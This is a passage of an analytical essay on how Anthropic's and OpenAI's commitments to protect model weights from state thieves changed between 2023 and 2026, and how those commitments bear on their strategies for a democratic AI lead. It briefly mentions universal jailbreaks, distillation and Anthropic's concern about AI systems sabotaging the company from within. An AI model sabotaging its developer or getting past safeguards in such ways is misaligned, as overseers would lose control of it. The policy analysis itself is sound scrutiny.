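| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Also excludes every other state-compromised insider, and anyone with access to systems that process the weights |

### From "some defense" to two lists

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. An appendix describes this as "some defense against state-level attackers". Anthropic didn't say how expensive theft would have to be. The $10 million that RAND allows for a routine state operation would hardly deter a government that badly wanted the model. Anthropic weakened the promise further in a footnote, which exempted about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing and left measures against those groups and against states for higher levels.

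Anthropic also gave what it called an early guess at what the next level, ASL-4, might involve. Stealing a model would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from many employees and the model itself. Reaching that level would probably take new security research and several years of planning. A model might need this protection if its weights offered "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". So in 2023 the company was already thinking about thieves who would use a stolen model to build better AI, the kind who matter most to a lead strategy.

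In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the general promise with a list of attackers the standard covers and a list of those it leaves out. The first list includes hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The second includes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups.

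Anthropic's security standard covers attacks in which a state hacking group tries the same thing on thousands of companies, including Anthropic, but not attacks by a group ordered to steal Anthropic's best model. A government that wanted to catch up in AI would presumably give that order, so the state attacks Anthropic undertakes to stop are the ones that matter least to its lead.

The policy's changelog describes the new lists as a clarification, which is partly fair because a list is easier to check than a phrase like "some defense". But Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to make theft expensive for a state that targeted the company.

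In October 2024, Anthropic also removed a commitment to monitor for distillation attacks, which its 2023 policy had called for even at the lower level, ASL-2. According to its changelog, it did so because models at that level had not reached a potentially harmful threshold. Distilling such a model would not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction, but it could still help a rival developer catch up, which Anthropic complains of in its 2028 paper.

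### The insiders excluded in May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. The footnote now distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders. It also excludes all insiders working for a state, whereas before it excluded only the highly sophisticated ones.

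"Minor" seems the wrong word for this exclusion, because the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal a model. "Sophisticated" describes their access, not their skill, so an ordinary engineer could be among them. Anthropic didn't say how many employees it excluded. The main list still has "internal employees" in scope, and readers learn only from the footnote that this means employees without access to the weights. The standard also falls short of RAND's SL3 on this point, since SL3 covers insiders who do have access.

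Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The main danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's protections. The few employees capable of stealing a model would therefore add little to the risk.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have had trouble meeting the earlier wording. It didn't say so, and it may have met that wording or had temporary measures in place. It published the change and the reasons for it in its changelog before the launch.

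### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, is the most detailed public account of the standard in practice. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model needed the standard, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and the company couldn't rule out that it had passed the threshold.

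The activation report is more direct about states than the policy is. It lists "nation-state attackers" as out of scope, along with sophisticated insiders, state-compromised insiders and attackers at the level of an advanced persistent threat. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group that can stay hidden in a network for a long time. The only state activity in scope is "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups". Anthropic's accompanying announcement describes the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

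Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights take up a lot of space, so a low enough limit would make copying them slow and give staff time to notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary. Other controls are more familiar:

- An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic had already discussed this control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*.
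- Employees' computers run only approved software.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review.
- Companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls.

About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected the standard to require. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

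These measures would also hinder a state. Anthropic hopes that the limit on outgoing data will eventually make it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker who has got deep into its systems. Putting states out of scope means only that Anthropic doesn't commit to stopping them and hasn't tried to show that it could.

### Why the standard leaves states out

Anthropic ties each level of security to a particular danger. The threshold that led it to activate ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use such a weapon. In practice, Anthropic has concentrated on biological weapons.

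Anthropic argues that a model like this is most dangerous in the hands of people who couldn't make such a weapon without it. State weapons programmes already have experts, so stealing the model would not, in Anthropic's words, "meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The company has to check this by testing whether the model has reached the next threshold, which covers models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected a model past that threshold to need ASL-4.

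This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but its one weak point is that a state that stole a model might not keep it to itself. The state could share the copy with an armed group it supports, publish it or lose it to other thieves, and people with basic training would then have the model without its safeguards. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route to wide misuse, but it aims to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, and it can't recall a public copy of the weights.

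### A thief who wants the model itself

The argument doesn't apply to a state that wants to use the model's general abilities for its own purposes or to speed up AI research, because of how Anthropic defined catastrophic risk in its 2023 policy. Anthropic limited the term to large-scale harm that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It considered "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" important but left them out of the policy. A rival state catching up in AI is that kind of process, so a theft could undo a democratic lead without adding much to the risks that the standard addresses.

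Anthropic did regard theft of the model by a state as harmful, and had warned the White House about it two months before activating the standard. It could still say that the model wouldn't help a state do harm, because "harm" has a narrower meaning in the security standard. But someone who read only that statement could easily conclude, contrary to Anthropic's warning, that theft by a state would hardly matter.

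The policy does eventually require protection from states on grounds closer to a lead strategy. In version 2.1, Anthropic split its threshold for automating AI research into two:

- **AI R&D-4:** the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This requires ASL-3 security.
- **AI R&D-5:** the model can dramatically speed up AI progress. This requires at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries".

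The two thresholds are far apart. Anthropic defines the upper one as fitting two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It puts that pace at about 35-fold a year in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. Two years of progress is therefore a 35 × 35, or roughly thousandfold, increase.

Suppose a model let its developer make 18 months of progress in a year. That gain of about 200-fold would be well below the upper threshold, so this rule would not require protection against a state that targeted the model. A rival that stole the model and got the same boost would make an extra six months of progress every year, which is a lot compared with a lead of 12 to 24 months.

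Anthropic says it accepts ASL-3 at the lower threshold because the dangers there "generally do not depend on model weight theft". It is mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within. That is a good reason to invest in monitoring the models, but it doesn't address what a rival developer could do with a stolen copy, a danger Anthropic outlined in 2023.

The requirement to stop states was also unfinished. In version 2.2, Anthropic still planned to explain in a later update what ASL-4 would involve. Another footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and this created a serious risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

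Anthropic could reply that a safety framework is meant to prevent catastrophes and doesn't have to protect anyone's lead, and that a promise to stop determined states would have been empty in 2025, given how hard RAND thought this was. Both points seem to me to be sound defences of the standard. But the lead strategy still depends on models that the standard doesn't commit Anthropic to protecting from the rival the strategy names.

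### Whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends partly on theirs. This led to a public dispute in November 2025 about what the standard covers. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, notes that corporate espionage teams are among the attackers the standard covers. He argues that if a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have physical access to the machines and could probably succeed.

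Habryka thinks neither exclusion covers the cloud companies. Almost everyone he asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, and the companies don't plausibly belong among the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources. He concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he doesn't call its choice of hosts especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year.

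Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. His main concern with models at this level, he said, was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

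The discussion then focused on the footnote, which defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". That could describe many data centre staff. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording. Habryka pointed out that, on this narrower reading, Anthropic has to be able to stop most cloud staff from stealing the weights. Karnofsky guessed that cloud staff would find the theft quite difficult, but he wasn't confident. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

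Neither side published evidence about how well the cloud companies protect the weights, so the exchange doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke its policy. Habryka has the better case on the wording, since an Anthropic employee defending the policy couldn't explain a phrase that decides whether thousands of people are in scope. The answer makes little difference to a lead over China. A foreign intelligence service that recruited someone at a cloud company to get Anthropic's models would be a state programme targeting Anthropic, and the standard excludes those however one reads "insider".

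### Score for the attackers in scope

Anthropic gets 2 out of 2 on this check for version 2.2 and the activation report. Both say that the company tries to stop untargeted state operations, and both explicitly put targeted ones out of scope. The confusion over insiders is a fault, but it doesn't make the position on states unclear.

Version 1.0 would have scored 1. It mentioned states, but a reader can't tell from "some defense" and "significant expense" which state operations Anthropic expected to stop. Anthropic's score on this check therefore rose with the October 2024 revision, which also withdrew the company's promise to make a targeted theft expensive.

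## What Anthropic said about state attackers in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and withdrew its promise to protect its most capable models from states. The previous version required security against theft by state-level adversaries for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new policy recommends roughly that kind of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to it alone.

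The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for its defences, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which describe its current protections. These documents make Anthropic's position on state attackers much easier to follow, but the company mentioned none of this in the main text of the lead strategy it published in May.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

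Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table with a row for each of four dangerous capabilities. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the next lists what it thinks every leading developer should do. In two of the rows, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop routine state operations, but its plans for itself are more modest.

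| What the model can do | Recommended to the whole industry | Planned by Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Security at roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security at roughly SL4, with states among the attackers | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development |

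The second row matters more for a lead, because a rival could use such a model to build better ones. A model would reach this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach it if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automation. Anthropic clarified in July that AI tools wouldn't meet this second test if they only kept progress steady while other factors slowed it down. As under the earlier threshold, a model could give a rival's research a large boost before Anthropic recommended SL4 for it.

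SL4 may also be too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that a theft wouldn't make anyone, including teams "backed by top-tier states", much more likely to cause a catastrophe. But such a state might well make it a top priority to steal a model that could automate AI research, and only SL5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

Developers that follow a credible, industry-wide safety regime would also be exempt from having to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a thief inside the regime would have to use the model safely, but much less sense for protecting a lead. If China joined such a regime and then stole an American model, the United States would lose its advantage even if China used the model responsibly.

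### Why Anthropic won't promise SL4 alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do, so one careful company can't make the world safe on its own. The first version of the policy promised a pause that, Williams and Freund note, covered both development and deployment. Anthropic now argues that this kind of pause could backfire, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

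The argument applies fairly well to stolen weights. If Anthropic reached SL4 and its American competitors didn't, a foreign intelligence service could steal a similar model from one of them. The extra security would probably have slowed Anthropic's research, and the American lead would be no safer. The argument gets weaker the further ahead Anthropic is, because a model stolen from a competitor would be worse than Anthropic's.

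In its February announcement of the new policy, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 is "currently not possible", but the policy recommends SL4. The quotation supports the claim that no company can stop the most determined states by itself, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't reach SL4. Anthropic didn't misuse the source, because it quoted RAND only to illustrate how hard the higher levels are. Still, a hasty reader could think RAND had ruled out the level the policy recommends.

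Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. It also said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, because a weak definition of ASL-4 would have let it say it was keeping its promises, and few readers would have noticed.

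### A pledge for when Anthropic is ahead

An appendix to the policy contains a firmer promise. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that passes the automated research threshold, and if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk was contained. It would delay development and deployment as needed until it had that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

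This promise binds Anthropic only when it is well ahead, so it suits a lead strategy much better than a promise that depends on competitors doing the same. It would presumably require something like SL4, because the industry recommendations do.

However, the pledge would do less to prevent theft than it appears to. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies, and with several companies close together, it may never have clear evidence. A delay also doesn't protect a model that already exists, since a thief could copy the weights while Anthropic was still working on its safety argument. If Anthropic discovered the theft, it might decide that its lead was gone and end the delay, but if the theft went unnoticed, Anthropic would be holding back while the thief caught up.

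Readers also disagree about how much the exact wording of such promises matters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect Anthropic or any other leading laboratory to change the threshold or work around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically fell short, he would expect the company to treat it as having crossed. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when this seems unnecessary. If he is right, the pledge to delay mostly shows what Anthropic intends, and what it does will depend on its judgement at the time.

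### The roadmap's security goals, by date

Anthropic grades itself against the roadmap's public goals but says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording of each goal, so readers can see what changed and when.

On 19 February, Anthropic wrote that it might "at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. It planned "moonshot" projects to explore unusual ways of stopping them. The candidates included a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment, a vetting programme for staff in high-risk roles, and a system that would let its own researchers use models without handling the raw weights. Anthropic committed only to choosing one to three projects and starting them by 1 April.

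Anthropic announced two security projects on 2 April 2026. The first was to build a prototype showing how its staff could work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of what this required, with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May. The second was to develop a way to prove which set of weights had produced a given output. This would mainly defend against tampering with a model and would do little to stop a thief from copying one.

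By then Anthropic had become much more worried about its existing defences, though the public didn't learn this until the end of August. In February it had treated an attack as a future possibility, but by April the threat had become a reason to reorganise the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April Anthropic judged that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Its new Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its access controls weren't built for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

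In the reorganisation, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

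On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the moonshot project's inventory from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general hardening. That seems sensible for a company whose exposure was growing faster than its defences. More importantly, Anthropic admitted in the same update that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

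RAND's SL5 list includes an isolated network, so Anthropic was close to saying that it didn't expect to reach SL5 before it built the models that would need it most. We can infer less about SL4, which doesn't require an isolated network.

Anthropic reported its results on 19 October. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and studied the systems that would take longest to change. It had also drawn up the inventory and begun using some of the controls. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the restrictions would slow its staff. The company "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls" because it gave priority to other work. It said it had broadly achieved the substantive parts of the goal.

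The October update only partly addresses the doubts raised in May. Anthropic said it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that it had become more hopeful about at least part of the idea. But it had said in May that finishing the study would give it a more confident view of isolated networks, and its public summary contains neither that view nor the costs and timelines that the study was meant to estimate. Anthropic may have good security reasons for keeping the costs and timelines private.

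### Hardening by July, automated research by early 2027

Anthropic's main open security goal is "leveling up across the board". It has a list of improvements that would make its weights and training systems harder to compromise, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to the goal, because it is now building its own. The goal's summary doesn't specify a security level or which attackers the improvements should stop, so Anthropic could meet the goal without readers learning whether it had reached SL4.

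In the same roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it is plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening deadline is up to six months later. Anthropic will presumably make many of the improvements well before July, so its models wouldn't be undefended in the meantime. Still, on the company's own dates, a state could have its strongest reason yet to steal a model while the main hardening work is unfinished.

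Anthropic also plans to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for governments that want to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. Any slowdown would give a thief more time to catch up. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Anthropic says its policy proposals shouldn't slow democracies relative to autocracies. The roadmap contains both the wish for a lead and doubts about protecting it, but doesn't connect them.

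### What the Risk Reports admit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February with the new policy, says in an appendix on the security of the company's weights that the ASL-3 programme is meant to protect them against "most non-state attackers". It again leaves sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company out of scope. It also gives a reason that the 2025 documents did not: defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

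This is a significant change from 2025, when Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that its models didn't warrant that much protection. In February 2026 it said, in effect, that it couldn't yet provide that protection. The two explanations are compatible, but a reader can infer only from the second what would probably happen if a capable state tried to steal the models.

Anthropic published its next full Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes its new appendix on model weights. According to this account, sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws are still out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the standard for stopping them.

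The comparison with other companies softens the admission a little, and Anthropic can't know its competitors' defences in detail. But what Anthropic says about itself is as clear as anything a leading developer could reasonably publish. The admission also matters for national strategy, because if no American company can stop such an attacker, a theft from any of the leading companies could erase much of the country's lead.

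ai.rud.is also reports three reasons why Anthropic expects the problem to get worse:

- The company is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so the attackers who want the weights are becoming more sophisticated than the ones a company can reliably stop.
- Anthropic is closing the other ways to get at a model's abilities, through stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation. This makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

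Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says AI lets attackers work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. A list of in-scope attackers that includes criminals and excludes states assumes that criminals can't do most of what states can, and AI is weakening that assumption.

The third reason applies to the 2028 paper, in which Anthropic asks the government to punish and deter distillation. If that works, Chinese developers will lose a cheap way to copy American models, and their government will have more reason to steal the weights. That doesn't make the request bad, but a government that follows the paper's advice should strengthen security at AI companies at the same time.

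An internal model disclosed in August makes theft even more relevant. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic has a model that appears more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. Outside customers can't use the model, so a rival can't distil it through ordinary accounts, and stealing the weights would be one of the few ways to get it.

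Apart from the new explanation, the two reports are similar. The ten security controls that the blogger lists from the August report are the ones Anthropic described in February. In August, Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. This seems fair, because knowing which controls had weaknesses would help a thief. But it means outsiders cannot judge how well the programme works even against the criminals it is supposed to stop.

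Independent review could help with this but has been limited so far. Mowshowitz notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic can now request an external review of a Risk Report but didn't do so for the August one, and he thinks it should next time. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined part of the February report, using some material that Anthropic hadn't published. METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This concerns the models' abilities rather than the security of their weights, but automated research is one of the capabilities for which Anthropic recommends SL4. If Anthropic is too confident that its models are far from that point, it may have less time to improve its security than it thinks.

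Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but now says he was wrong. He thinks Anthropic is revealing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it had no obligation to disclose.

### Security and strategy side by side

The table puts Anthropic's main statements about security and about the lead in order.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about security | What it said about a lead |
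|---|---|---|
| January | | Amodei wants a buffer of a few years over autocracies |
| February | Protection from states becomes an industry recommendation; the Risk Report says stopping them is beyond what the company has achieved | |
| 5 May | The roadmap doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years | |
| 14 May | | The 2028 paper hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and doesn't discuss stolen weights |
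| 14 August | The Risk Report says no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers | |
| 31 August | The company reveals that its exposure had been outgrowing its defences in April | |
| 19 October | The roadmap reports prototypes of extreme security, without a focus on physical controls | |

Anthropic published its doubts about isolated networks nine days before the 2028 paper. Its timeframe of one to two years runs until May 2028, which covers most of the period in which the paper proposes to build up the American lead. The February Risk Report had been public for more than two months when the paper came out. The paper could have quoted either document without revealing anything new to an attacker.

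The 2028 paper left out information that was already public, even though it was addressed to policymakers and Anthropic had said in its February announcement that publicising the gaps between its own security and its recommendations could help bring about better policy. Different teams probably wrote the security and strategy documents, and a policy paper can't include everything. Anthropic also reasonably waited until August to describe the problems of early April, since an announcement at the time would have told attackers when to strike. Neither point explains why the paper omitted what had already been published.

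### Scores for the present level and the commitment

Anthropic scores 2 out of 2 for stating its present level of security. The Risk Reports are dated, name the kinds of attacker the programme is designed to stop, and say that the company can't yet stop capable states. A stricter reader might give it a 1, because Anthropic describes what the programme is meant to do but offers little evidence that it works. But the score is only for making a clear statement, and judging whether the statement is true requires outside evidence.

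It also scores 2 for the status of its commitment. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations unilaterally, and explains when it would delay a model instead. Version 2.2 would have scored 1, because its promise of protection from states was unfinished and depended partly on competitors. Anthropic was therefore more candid about its commitment in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it had stopped promising to protect its most capable models from states.

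## OpenAI's coalition strategy and its security commitments

Anthropic discusses theft frankly in its security documents but leaves it out of the main text of its 2028 paper. OpenAI has done nearly the opposite. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put security first when he called for a coalition of democracies in 2024, and an April 2026 strategy paper has a section on protecting the company's models. But OpenAI's safety framework doesn't make clear whether the company tries to stop states from stealing them.

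### Security as the first proposal

Altman published his article in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, less than three months before Amodei's essay on an "entente". Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, describes it as a set of steps that companies and governments should take so that democratic AI prevails over an authoritarian version. Altman named China and Russia as rivals. He wrote that the United States was ahead but couldn't count on staying there, and he didn't say how long its lead was.

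In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman (2024) proposed security measures first, followed by proposals on computing infrastructure and trade policy. He wrote that American companies needed to "craft robust security measures to ensure that our coalition maintains the lead". He was concerned about hackers stealing model weights and training data, and he wanted companies and the government to develop the defences together "as quickly as possible".

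Altman's list may not be in order of importance, but its wording ties security directly to the coalition's lead. Neither Amodei's essay of the same year nor the main text of Anthropic's 2028 paper does this. Someone who read only Altman's article would at least know that the coalition could lose its lead through theft.

Altman didn't say how easily states could steal the models. His phrase "need to craft" implies that good enough defences didn't exist yet, but he was writing about American companies in general and didn't say which attackers OpenAI could stop. He also proposed a partnership, though he could have asked for a legal requirement. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but thought his op-ed fell short and wanted Congress to act more decisively.

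OpenAI had already described some of the defences it wanted in a May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It warned that sophisticated attackers with strategic aims were pursuing AI, and it proposed six measures. The most ambitious was to keep weights encrypted until they reached an approved chip, so that a stolen file would be useless anywhere else. OpenAI also called for isolated networks and better physical security at data centres. These were proposals for research and investment, and OpenAI gave no date for putting them in place.

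### A lead to spend on defence

OpenAI told the White House in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan that America's lead was not wide and was narrowing. A year later, its strategy *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) assumed that the lead would disappear. The company expects AI with advanced hacking abilities to spread around the world almost regardless of what anyone does, and it asks whether democracies can turn "today's temporary capability lead into lasting defensive advantage" before malicious actors catch up.

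OpenAI plans to get the best models to people who defend computer systems, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It vets these users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and gives the most trusted ones more capable models with fewer restrictions. They include government agencies, security companies and banks. OpenAI hopes to reach small hospitals and water utilities through intermediaries, and to extend the programme to allied countries over time.

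Theft would do less damage to this plan than to one that needs a permanent lead, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever has the model. But theft would leave defenders less time for repairs. Suppose defenders need 12 months to fix the most important systems, and a rival would take nine months to build a comparable model. The systems that defenders haven't reached by then would be exposed for up to three months. If the rival stole the model in month three, unrepaired systems would be exposed for up to nine.

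OpenAI treats protecting its models as part of the strategy. It calls preventing unauthorised access to a model and its weights "one of the most important safety controls" for AI with these abilities, and says it wants to reduce the risk of leaks, theft and distillation. The measures it lists are tighter access controls, better separation of sensitive systems, closer monitoring and tests by outside organisations. It also says companies must take the danger from insiders as seriously as that from intruders.

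In this section, OpenAI describes the thieves only as "malicious actors". Elsewhere in the paper, it mentions increasingly sophisticated hacking by state-backed groups, and worries that competitors in "adversarial jurisdictions" will soon match American models. It doesn't consider that the hackers might steal a model for the competitors. It also doesn't ask the government for help against theft, as Anthropic did in 2025. It asks for faster sharing of threat intelligence, but says this is to detect misuse of its models.

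OpenAI's policy papers later in 2026 put more weight on regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June blueprint for a federal framework, proposes national rules based on state safety laws, a stronger federal testing institution and a government-wide plan for resilience. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, returns to the brief "defender's window" and asks governments to require frontier developers "to secure the systems they control". That goes further than the partnership Altman proposed in 2024, although a developer could claim to have complied by securing its systems against criminals but not against states.

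Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". That stake gives a government that lags behind a reason to steal such a system.

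### Protections at the High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
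| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
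| **Security required** | A published list of controls | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's published list contains the measures you would expect from a well-run technology company, with some additions for AI. OpenAI limits access to what each job requires, uses several layers of defence and monitors its systems around the clock. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, and outside auditors check the controls. OpenAI says its practices align with established standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. These are general information security standards, so meeting them is little evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could take a model.

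OpenAI says its security is designed "to protect against external and internal adversaries". That phrase covers every possible thief but doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping any particular one. The section on security controls doesn't mention states or any of RAND's levels. OpenAI requires itself to keep detailed threat models, so it presumably has an internal list of attackers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, asked the company to say "which threats and actors you plan to be robust to" and which it doesn't, citing Anthropic's policy as the inspiration.

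The rule for AI self-improvement comes closest to the concerns of a lead strategy. Security is the only safeguard OpenAI requires for a model that reaches High in this category. OpenAI explains that large investments in security and safety research must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it needs to make significant progress on them before then. This plan is sensible, and it applies to models that a rival developer would badly want. But the framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a rival catching up doesn't meet that definition.

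The promise to halt at Critical looks stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy on protection from states, because it doesn't depend on other companies acting first. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It would have to say so publicly, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

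The exception does not endanger a lead if the other developer is Chinese, since China would already have a comparable model and less reason to steal OpenAI's. It matters more if the other developer is American, because China might then have no such model, and OpenAI could relax its defences while a state still had a strong reason to steal from it.

### Who decides that the protection is enough

A group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI says the group can't block a decision by delaying it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

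Altman therefore has the last word, below the board, on whether OpenAI's security is sufficient. He also wrote the article that made security a condition of the coalition's lead, which might make him more demanding than another chief executive. But he has to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors, and better security can slow research down. The framework doesn't require any outside body to agree with him, and the test he must apply, "sufficiently minimize", doesn't mention any class of thief.

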